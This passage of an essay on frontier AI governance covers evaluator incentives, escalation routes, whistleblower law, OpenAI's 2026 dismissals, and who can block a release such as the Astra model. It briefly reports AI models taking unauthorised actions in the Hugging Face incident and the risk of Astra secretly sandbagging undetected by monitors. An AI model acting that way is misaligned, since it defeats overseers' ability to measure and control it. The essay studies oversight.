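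Evaluators also need opportunities for promotion. If all the senior jobs are in development, an ambitious evaluator will want to impress the people who might offer them one. A company can reduce this pressure by creating well-paid senior posts in evaluation.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus is harder to copy, because evaluators rarely learn the right answer about a threshold. A company could still reward work that someone else can verify, such as complete records of failed runs. It should also look at the developers' incentives. Boeing included product safety in its executives' bonuses, but the panel calculated that it made up only about 4 percent of the annual award for 2022, so an executive could do badly on safety with little effect on pay.

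A separate reporting line gives evaluators another manager to turn to, but it can exist mainly on paper, as Boeing discovered. An employee can check by asking who assigned their work last month, approved their last holiday and wrote their last review. If a product manager did all three, the employee doesn't have a separate reporting line in practice.

It also matters who testers ultimately report to. At OpenAI they apparently report, through the head of safety, to an executive who also oversees research. This may protect them from a product manager but not from the research organisation's goals. Evidence from the 2007–08 financial crisis favours a reporting line that goes higher. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found better share returns at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, according to Balasubramanyan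 and colleagues. Share returns are only a rough guide to safety, however. A board also can't supervise testers from day to day, but the head of safety could do that and report to the board.

Rotating evaluators can keep them from becoming too attached to one group. It is a poor substitute for changing who sets their pay, because the next manager may want a launch just as much. Gujarat already barred auditing firms from checking the same plant more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. Rotation between subjects also wastes expertise, since a biologist can't swap places with a cybersecurity specialist. A company could instead keep evaluators in the same subject but move them between groups working on different models about every 18 months, with each staying a few weeks to train a successor.

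Fixing the test plan in advance works on the judgement itself. Before seeing any scores, evaluators write down:

- which tools the model will have and how many attempts it will get
- how they will count partial successes
- what result would mean that the model has crossed the threshold
- when they will repeat a test, with the same rule for high scores and low ones

The hypothetical cybersecurity evaluator would then have decided whether to build the better tools before knowing that the score was 52. A fixed plan can miss unexpected problems, so evaluators should be free to add tests. They could raise the danger rating immediately based on an extra test, but would need a second person's agreement to lower it. They would also need a second person's agreement to discard a faulty test, whether its result suggested more danger or less.

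A second reader is most useful for close results. The evaluators in the earlier example miss 40 percent of crossings and so issue 840 all-clears, 80 of them wrong. Suppose 250 of the 840 had scores near the threshold, including 50 of the 80 wrong ones. A second evaluator rereads those 250, catches 30 of the 50 and raises 10 new false alarms. That leaves 800 all-clears, of which 50 are wrong, so the chance of a crossing after an all-clear falls from 9.5 to about 6.3 percent.

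The reader should come from outside the development group and reach a view before seeing the first evaluator's conclusion. Otherwise the reader may share the first evaluator's loyalties or defer to a colleague. Rereading can't help with the other 30 wrong all-clears, whose scores were nowhere near the threshold. If the model scored low because evaluators gave it poor tools, the transcripts may look entirely reassuring, and only a more demanding test plan would reveal the danger.

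A company can introduce fixed test plans and second readers before its next launch without reorganising anyone. Changing who sets evaluators' pay may have to wait for the next round of reviews, but the company should announce that change when it embeds them, because evaluators who expect a product manager to decide their next raise may write an undemanding test plan in the first place.

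## Carrying a contested finding past the manager who disagrees

An evaluator can follow a demanding test plan and get an alarming result that their manager thinks is wrong. The manager may well be right. But if the manager also controls who else hears about the result, they alone decide a question that the company meant its senior leaders to answer.

### One result, two structures

Suppose a company's model scores 63 percent on a biology test with a threshold of 60. The evaluator's manager suspects that some questions leaked into the model's training data, which would inflate the score. The evaluator doubts it. The launch is 15 working days away, and writing new questions to check would take 10.

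In a standalone team, the manager is the team's head, who writes to the advisory group and the board committee on the same day. OpenAI's written process for its monthly report was roughly like this in 2023. Only the head can delay, soften or stop the finding before it leaves the team.

After a split by subject, the manager is the biology lead. The lead reports the finding to the head of safety, who tells a research executive, who decides whether to raise it with the advisory group. Any of these three people can delay, soften or stop the finding before it reaches the group. The group's chair can do the same before it reaches the board committee, which hears only what the chair or the company's leaders pass on.

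None of them has to hide anything for the finding to fade. Each might write something like this:

| Writer | What the next person reads |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | The model scored 63 percent against a threshold of 60, so we can't rule out that it has crossed. |
| Biology lead | The model scored close to the threshold, but some questions may have leaked into training. |
| Head of safety | Biology results are near the threshold, and we are checking one test. |
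| Research executive | No confirmed crossings. One biology test is under review. |

Each line fairly summarizes the one above it, but a director who read only the last would not learn that the model had scored above the threshold.

Each additional person also adds delay. If each person takes three working days, the advisory group hears of the finding after three days in the first structure and nine in the second. Only the first leaves enough time to write the new questions before launch.

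If each person in the reporting chain passes on nine in ten findings intact, 90 percent reach senior leaders through one person and about 73 percent through three. The real figure for three people is probably higher, because a result that convinces the biology lead will usually convince the head of safety too. But the lost findings will mostly be the contested ones, which senior leaders most need to see.

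Extra readers are useful when they catch a faulty test before the company loses a launch because of it. A standalone team also has a weakness: if its head suppresses a finding, the finding may have no other way to reach people outside the team. A company that splits its team can keep the reporting route short by letting each subject lead write directly to the advisory group.

The route that findings take at OpenAI is unclear. The three subject leads report to the head of safety, who in July reported to a research executive, but findings may not follow those reporting lines. Under the 2025 framework, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, and the framework does not require them to pass through these managers first.

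### How a route disappears without a repeal

A company's rules might let "the head of evaluation" write to the board committee at any time. If the company then moves the head to another job and divides the work among three leads, nobody holds the post, so nobody can use the right. Comparing the rules before and after would not reveal the loss, because the wording is the same. If one of the leads tries to write to the committee, the legal department can correctly reply that the rule refers to someone else.

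Under OpenAI's 2026 governance document, the head of preparedness holds one of the rights to propose changes, but the company apparently no longer has a head of preparedness. That loss is minor, but losing a right to reach the board in the same way would be much more serious.

An escalation route can also fail when the person who receives the concerns leaves. An evaluator may be used to raising doubts privately with one sympathetic member of the advisory group. At OpenAI, the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a route that depends on one member may not last long.

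The gap left by an empty post is easy to fix. A named deputy can cover it, but the deputy could leave too, so every subject lead should have the right to take a contested finding to the board.

### OpenAI's routes on paper

An OpenAI evaluator can raise a contested finding through several routes besides their managers. Most come from the 2025 framework and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took its current form on 12 January and covers contractors as well as employees.

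| Route | Who can start it | Who receives it | Deadline for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report before a covered release | Nobody named | Safety Advisory Group | None |
| Request for a summary of test results and the group's recommendation | Any employee | That employee | None |
| AI safety concern | Any employee or contractor | Compliance department, which may pass it on | None |
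| Misconduct report | Any employee or contractor | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal and others | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days |
| Demand for reports and information | Board's Safety and Security Committee | The committee | None |
| Report to a public authority | Any employee or contractor | Regulators, police or legislators | Depends on the authority |

The summary, the easiest of these to overlook, lets an evaluator check what happened to a finding, though it doesn't move the finding upwards. If it describes biology results as "near the threshold" when the evaluator measured 63 against a threshold of 60, someone has softened the finding. OpenAI limits the right to see the summary when information is highly sensitive, as the details of a biology test could easily be.

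An evaluator who wants to go further can escalate an AI safety concern to Compliance, anonymously if necessary, through a service called the Integrity Line. Compliance reviews it with "relevant subject matter experts". It can then pass the concern to senior leaders, the advisory group or the board committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it.

This procedure has a flaw in a company organised by subject, because the obvious expert on a biology test is the biology lead, whose judgement the evaluator is disputing. OpenAI confirms that there is no conflict of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but the policy contains no such check for safety concerns.

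How the evaluator words the concern could matter a great deal. OpenAI says the review is meant to find out whether the right people are deciding "based on sufficient information". Compliance staff can't settle whether test questions leaked, so a complaint that the manager is wrong about the leak will probably achieve nothing. But they can check in an afternoon a complaint that the advisory group has never seen the 63 percent figure.

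The policy also has stricter deadlines for misconduct than for safety concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, praises the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update, but both are in the part on misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell the person when the review is over. The boundary between the two categories is also odd, because noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is an example of a safety concern, while an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies is misconduct. An evaluator who reports a skipped test therefore gets a deadline only if they believe someone skipped it on purpose.

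AIWI still calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. Its most relevant criticism here is that the policy gives someone who disagrees with the outcome no appeal and no direct path to the board committee. Compliance decides whether the committee hears of a concern, so it too can stop one from going further, though it has no launch to protect.

OpenAI prohibits retaliation, including obvious forms such as reducing someone's responsibilities and subtler ones such as isolating them. Its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exception is reasonable, since raising a concern shouldn't protect poor work, but a bad review after an escalation could be either retaliation or honest feedback, and the evaluator would have to show which.

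### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's published reporting route is narrower. According to AIWI, Anthropic's policy on noncompliance and retaliation applies to suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) lists three main channels for raising safety concerns at Anthropic, with confidentiality protections.

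A specific officer who knows the safety rules is a better recipient for a technical finding than a general compliance department. But the biology evaluator might have nothing to report under this policy, because managers who followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion have not breached anything. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern would cover this case, because it includes emerging risks from new capabilities.

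Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers another possible route, since its July version provides for external review of the company's risk reports. A manager can't easily put off an outside reviewer who asks about a borderline score, provided the score is in the material the reviewer sees. Research partners and evaluation organisations also appear to be able to use the noncompliance policy, and could do so if they found that the score was missing.

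None of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had published a whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI. Google DeepMind's staff may have a good internal route for raising concerns, but outsiders can't see who receives a concern or how soon that person must answer. A regulator comparing the three companies would therefore have to ask each one for its policy.

### What California law gives evaluators

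California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, gives some of these routes legal force. It protects a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. FindLaw's text of the law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that injures someone.

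Every member of a standalone evaluation team plainly fits that description, but an embedded evaluator whose contract reads "research engineer, biology" may have to argue that they do too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition ambiguous. It could include anyone who works on information security, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A company that moves its evaluators can remove the doubt by copying the legal wording into their job descriptions.

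The protection applies when the employee tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It therefore covers the biology evaluator who tells the head of safety. The list does not include journalists or outside testing organisations, and the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

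The finding also qualifies only if it concerns a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a finding that the model makes human hackers far more effective would not qualify, however large the likely damage. The employee also needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and it is debatable whether a score of 63 percent on a test that may have leaked meets that standard.

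The second way to qualify is open to every employee and doesn't depend on the size of the danger. California already protected people who report violations of law, and SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework or to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The evaluator might have a stronger case if the imaginary company announced that every biology result was below the threshold.

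Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and report on it to the board every quarter. The law therefore gives staff a route to the directors that no manager can close, but it is slow. A quarterly report has less than a one in four chance of falling in the three weeks before the launch. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports. The company may still provide both in practice.

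Anonymity is weakest for the people most likely to need it. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made a report, and the law does not explicitly bar them from trying. If four people in a biology group have seen a result and one has been arguing about it for a week, no software will hide who reported it. Splitting a large team into small subject groups makes reporters easier to identify.

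The fines are small for companies of this size. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because the employee can seek damages and a court order, and the law shifts the burden of proof towards the employer. Contractors and outside evaluators don't get these protections.

AIWI recommends talking to a lawyer before raising anything serious, even internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who reported internally made up over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably tell their employer first, so this figure doesn't prove that internal reports are riskier than external ones. The law is firmer evidence of the risk, because the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, doesn't protect someone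 from retaliation if they tell only the company and not the securities regulator.

The California Attorney General, at least, is likely to want to hear from evaluators. In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing warning signs and failing to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. These are one side's claims, but an investigator who can't get documents from a company has good reason to listen to its evaluators.

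### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that examined it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

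A week later the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They argued that if people can now be suddenly dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed.

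OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

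The three give different accounts of their own cases:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and believed that senior people supported the work.
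- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission for recruiting purposes and had asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

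Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three employees and that its stated reason was how they handled information. By 9 October the company had not disclosed what the information was, who received it or which rules the three had broken. It is also not known whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs.

The two accounts conflict most directly on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls them clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". The board committee could largely resolve this by asking for the date of each written rule, proof that the three had received it, and the dates of the conduct. Both accounts could be partly true if a rule existed on paper but everyone, including managers, ignored it.

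The case provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's formal routes work. The letter doesn't describe any of the three filing a concern with Compliance, and Balesni was already in contact with board members. The letter also doesn't claim protection under SB 53. METR would not be a protected recipient anyway, and OpenAI's own policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The rules for talking to outside assessors are especially important because an evaluator who gets them wrong can lose both their job and their legal protection.

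The claim about fear is plausible but unmeasured. It comes from three people with an obvious interest in the matter, who were no longer at the company to see the effects. But employees could be afraid even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, because if they don't know what their colleagues did, they can't tell how to avoid doing it themselves, and the safest guess is to say less. Korbak also says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. The leads for all three catastrophic risks report to whoever holds that post, so an evaluator who needs the head of safety to carry a contested finding upwards may now hesitate.

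A company often has good legal and privacy reasons not to explain a dismissal, but it can still publish the rule it enforced, with examples of what staff may tell an outside assessor and who can approve an exception. The letter includes much the same request. OpenAI could also compare the number of safety concerns raised per month before and after October. A sharp fall would support the letter's claim, since the models are unlikely to have become less worrying that month.

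### The parts of a working route

The recipient should be a person outside the evaluator's chain of command, with a deputy. The chair of the advisory group is a natural choice. A shared mailbox would work poorly because each reader can assume that someone else has replied.

The recipient should have to answer in writing, with reasons, within a fixed time. Three working days is enough to read one finding and ask a few questions. If no answer comes, the finding goes automatically to the chair of the board committee. Without this rule, a busy or reluctant manager could stop a finding by not replying, because in most companies unanswered messages go no further.

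The board committee should get a copy of the finding on the day the evaluator sends it, in the evaluator's own words and on no more than one page. At one finding a month, directors would read at most 12 pages a year and wouldn't have to act on any of them, which should address any concern about being overwhelmed by technical disputes. If there were many more findings, directors would want to know why evaluators and managers disagreed so often.

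Finally, any evaluator should be able to use the route without a manager's permission and without first trying every other channel. The manager should get a copy at the same time and be able to attach a reply, but not delay the finding to write one. At the imaginary company, the chair and the board committee would see the 63 percent figure on the first day, along with the biology lead's argument that the questions had leaked. The chair's answer would be due three days later. That would leave 12 working days before the launch, enough for the 10 days of work that could show who was right.

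## Who can block a release

Getting the 63 percent score to the advisory group's chair on the first day helps only if the chair can act on it. If the chair wants the launch to wait for the new biology questions and the chief executive does not, the outcome depends on which of five powers the chair has.

| Power | What the chair could do about the launch | Example from another field | Who has it at OpenAI |
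|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend waiting, which the chief executive may ignore | A financial auditor suggests better controls to a company's managers | Safety Advisory Group |
| Require a written answer | Make the chief executive give reasons for going ahead | The US transport secretary must reply in writing to the national accident investigators' recommendations | Nobody, under the published rules |
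| Hold | Stop the launch until the chief executive personally restarts it | A Toyota assembly worker pulls a cord, and the line stops unless a team leader clears the problem | Nobody, for releases |
| Veto | Stop the launch, with no way for the chief executive to restart it | A drug factory's quality unit rejects a batch | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Reverse | Have the model withdrawn after launch | A court cancels a building permit | The board |

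If the chair can only advise or demand an answer, the launch goes ahead unless the chief executive changes their mind. A hold stops the launch until a senior person takes responsibility for going ahead.

A company can't always undo the effects of a release. It can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it can't take back an attack program the model has already written for someone. If the company has published the model's files, it can't withdraw the model at all.

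### What OpenAI's framework allows

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose others. But OpenAI says its leaders can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the chief executive can launch a model without waiting for tests the group has requested.

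The framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible guidance for advisers, but it could discourage the group from recommending a long delay even when it thinks one is necessary.

OpenAI commits to documenting the group's reasoning and publishing its own reasons for major releases. It doesn't require the chief executive to answer the group's objections, so it can publish its reasons for a release without mentioning that anyone objected.

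The Preparedness team had no veto over releases in 2023 either, so breaking it up could not have removed one. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, describes the first version as limiting development and deployment according to risk levels. The team kept the scorecard that recorded those levels, but OpenAI's leaders made the final decisions.

Breaking up the team could have removed some of its influence over releases. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing only those rated high or lower. Whoever proposed a rating above those limits could make leaders choose between following the rule and openly disputing the rating. The 2025 version kept rules of this kind but doesn't name the people who prepare the report on a model's risks.

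Overruling a well-known head of preparedness could also do a chief executive more harm than overruling a biology lead whom few outsiders know. Senators and reporters would ask about the first, especially if the head resigned. This is speculation, since there is no public record of a head of preparedness forcing a delay this way, but it is the most plausible way that removing the team could have affected a release.

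### The board committee's power to halt

OpenAI has a stronger check outside its management. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI.

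Under both agreements, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the committee can do this even where the risk thresholds would permit release. The committee could therefore stop the biology model's release without first determining whether the 63 percent score was inflated.

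The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that every release must wait for the committee's consent, or that a release can proceed unless the committee refuses consent. The memorandum says the right should match earlier practice but doesn't describe that practice. It requires OpenAI to give the contract to the attorney general but doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

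The 2025 framework predates these agreements and describes a weaker committee. In that version, the committee can review decisions and demand information, and the full board may reverse decisions. An evaluator who read only the framework would not know that the committee itself can halt a release. OpenAI should correct this when it rewrites the document.

The agreements also partly protect the committee's independence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its members get. On safety questions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

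Other committee members may sit on both boards. The agreements require at least two foundation directors, one of them Kolter, to stay off the company's board, but the second need not join the committee. Delaware Public Media (2025) reported a stricter requirement than the agreements contain, saying that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the committee. The foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. LAist reported that the foundation's stake was about 26 percent, worth $130 billion, at the time of the restructuring, and that OpenAI had not responded to a request for details on how it would keep the foundation independent.

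A state can enforce the commitments. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media that she would sue if necessary. Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must also notify the California Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority. Moving evaluators between departments does not change that authority, so OpenAI probably did not have to notify California of the changes reported in August 2026.

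Outsiders can't tell how often the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. If the committee has never blocked a release, it may be too weak to try, or strong enough that managers fix problems before bringing it a launch. A regulator could tell which is true by asking how many launches the committee reviewed in the past year and what conditions it set.

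### How OpenAI handled Astra

The Astra model was the first real test of OpenAI's rules for the Critical level. OpenAI was already slowing down when the test began. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It let each kind of work resume only after checking it. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

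On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It began imposing stricter security controls, extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

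When OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many Astra workloads also remained paused, although some training and evaluation already met the new standard. The company was moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out that level.

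OpenAI's slowdown doesn't show that an evaluator's result alone could stop training. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* presented the slowdown as following the evidence about Astra, but OpenAI wrote in its September account that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident. If the pause began as soon as staff traced the break-in on 20 July, it ended before the finding of 6 August. The finding still had a substantial effect, because it led OpenAI to tighten security and pause work that didn't meet the tighter standard.

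OpenAI deserves credit for rating Astra at the Critical level, because it could have used an outside security laboratory's results to justify a lower rating. The laboratory, Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI relied instead on its own experts' tests, in which Astra broke into hardened software.

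### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI argued that its safeguards had reduced two dangers sufficiently: people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions on its own.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got past Astra, though a real attacker would also face separate filters and account monitoring. OpenAI set stricter limits for users it considered high-risk and initially gave advanced cyber access only to a small group of testers.

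On unauthorised actions, OpenAI cited Astra's better record of staying within its limits and a monitor that could stop it. It also reported that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This supports releasing the model to customers, but it gives little reassurance about internal research, because the models in that incident ran without those safeguards.

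In its system card, OpenAI acknowledges some of the remaining risk, including that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly sandbagging. Someone had to accept that risk. OpenAI says an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and its leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI didn't mention the board committee in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. The committee may have approved the release, chosen not to intervene, or only received a briefing. OpenAI should disclose which of these happened for a model at the highest risk level in its rules, even if the committee's discussions stay confidential.

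The launch was also one of several decisions that someone might have wanted to block. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack for users without special access, and 92 percent for users in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Widening that programme could therefore increase the danger more than the original launch did. The 2025 framework covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, and any power to block a launch should cover them too.

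### Did OpenAI follow its own halt rule?

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed Astra's development considerably but never reported a complete halt. Whether it broke the rule depends on how the rule's wording is interpreted.

OpenAI's table of thresholds requires a halt for a model that has a "Critical" capability, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had one until about 1 September. On that reading, nothing had to stop in August. But elsewhere OpenAI requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach the Critical level, and it has sometimes given models the higher rating when in doubt. It should apply the same caution when deciding whether to halt.

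The word "specified" is also open to dispute. OpenAI can argue that it specified the necessary controls on 7 August, when it listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption and universal monitoring. In that case, the halt ended on the day it began. A critic can reply that a list of measures is not a standard. The framework's appendix describes safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI released Astra before publishing its promised revision of the framework.

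Stein-Perlman had raised a related problem in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He called the High standard "super vague" because safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk sound necessary and sufficient at any level of danger. OpenAI used a phrase almost identical to "sufficiently minimize" to justify releasing Astra.

The lenient reading is defensible, and halting all work would have had a downside for safety, because some of that work was research on safeguards. But the executives who wanted to release Astra were also the people with authority to interpret the rule. An advisory group that disagreed could only have recommended the stricter reading. The rule would bind the executives only if someone else, such as the board committee, decided when the halt begins and ends.

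### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The three companies divide the decision differently. The table gives the published rules with their dates, because all three companies revise them often.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Preparedness Framework, April 2025, and the state agreements of October 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 version | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version |
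| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An appropriate governance body, with several internal councils as examples |
| Can anyone below the chief executive block? | No | Possibly the Responsible Scaling Officer | Possibly a council, by withholding approval |
| Role of the board | Can reverse a decision, and its committee can halt a release | Learns of the decision before the company goes ahead | None stated |

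Anthropic's rule comes closest to giving a safety officer a veto. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree to a release, either can stop it, but the 2025 text doesn't say what happens when they disagree. In October 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder is harder to pressure than an ordinary employee, but a research leader may want the model released. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, so a regulator should check whether the current version still requires a decision from both officers.

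At Google DeepMind, a council whose approval is required for a model's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) could in principle refuse. Responsibility is less clear, because the company's safety framework lists several bodies as examples and doesn't assign every decision to one of them. Google DeepMind updated the framework in September 2025 and April 2026, and describes making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which also leaves open who makes them.

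OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about how much power to give outsiders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's federal proposal of June 2026 would not let an evaluator block a deployment. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. These positions don't show how either company would behave if its own launch were blocked, since a veto is easier to support in a policy proposal than to accept in practice.

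Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's pause. It told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic may be right, but it was judging its own safeguards, and a veto held by someone else is meant to guard against errors in that judgement.

### The quality unit in a drug factory

US drug regulations require every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject each batch. A finished batch stays in quarantine while the unit tests samples and checks the production records for unexplained errors. The unit approves the batch if the results meet the specification, and the head of production can't ship a batch that fails, even to meet an order.

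This veto works partly because the factory set the specification before making the batch. The unit and the production staff may argue about whether a test was faulty, but the acceptable level of contamination is already settled. A manager who ignored the unit would also be breaking the law, which the Food and Drug Administration enforces through factory inspections.

AI companies could immediately adopt two features of this system by keeping a model in quarantine until someone approves it and basing that approval on a specification written in advance. The veto is harder to transfer because a rejected model may represent months of work by the whole company, whereas a factory that rejects a batch loses one among many. Evaluators also know far less about measuring the danger of a model than chemists know about measuring an impurity, and the less certain a test is, the more often a veto will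 stop something harmless.

Legal authority doesn't guarantee honest decisions either. Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer subject to these rules, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2013 to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the regulator, and agreed to pay $500 million.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA's decisions more closely resemble a model release because they involve a single expensive vehicle, a public schedule and uncertain evidence. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

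The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that schedule pressure had affected managers' judgement and that the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. This authority would have its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA eventually created separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. A project manager needs their agreement to accept certain risks. If they refuse, the dispute goes up both the management and technical chains, if necessary to the head of the agency. The manager can sometimes continue in the meantime, but has to tell the next level that the work is going ahead at risk. This is closer to a hold than a veto, because a senior official can overrule the objection but has to be told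 about it.

In 2006, for example, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery on the second flight after the Columbia accident, because more foam might come loose. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

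The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a risky decision can turn out well. But named people objected, Griffin made the decision, and everyone knew why they disagreed. OpenAI's public account of the Astra release doesn't show whether anyone objected.

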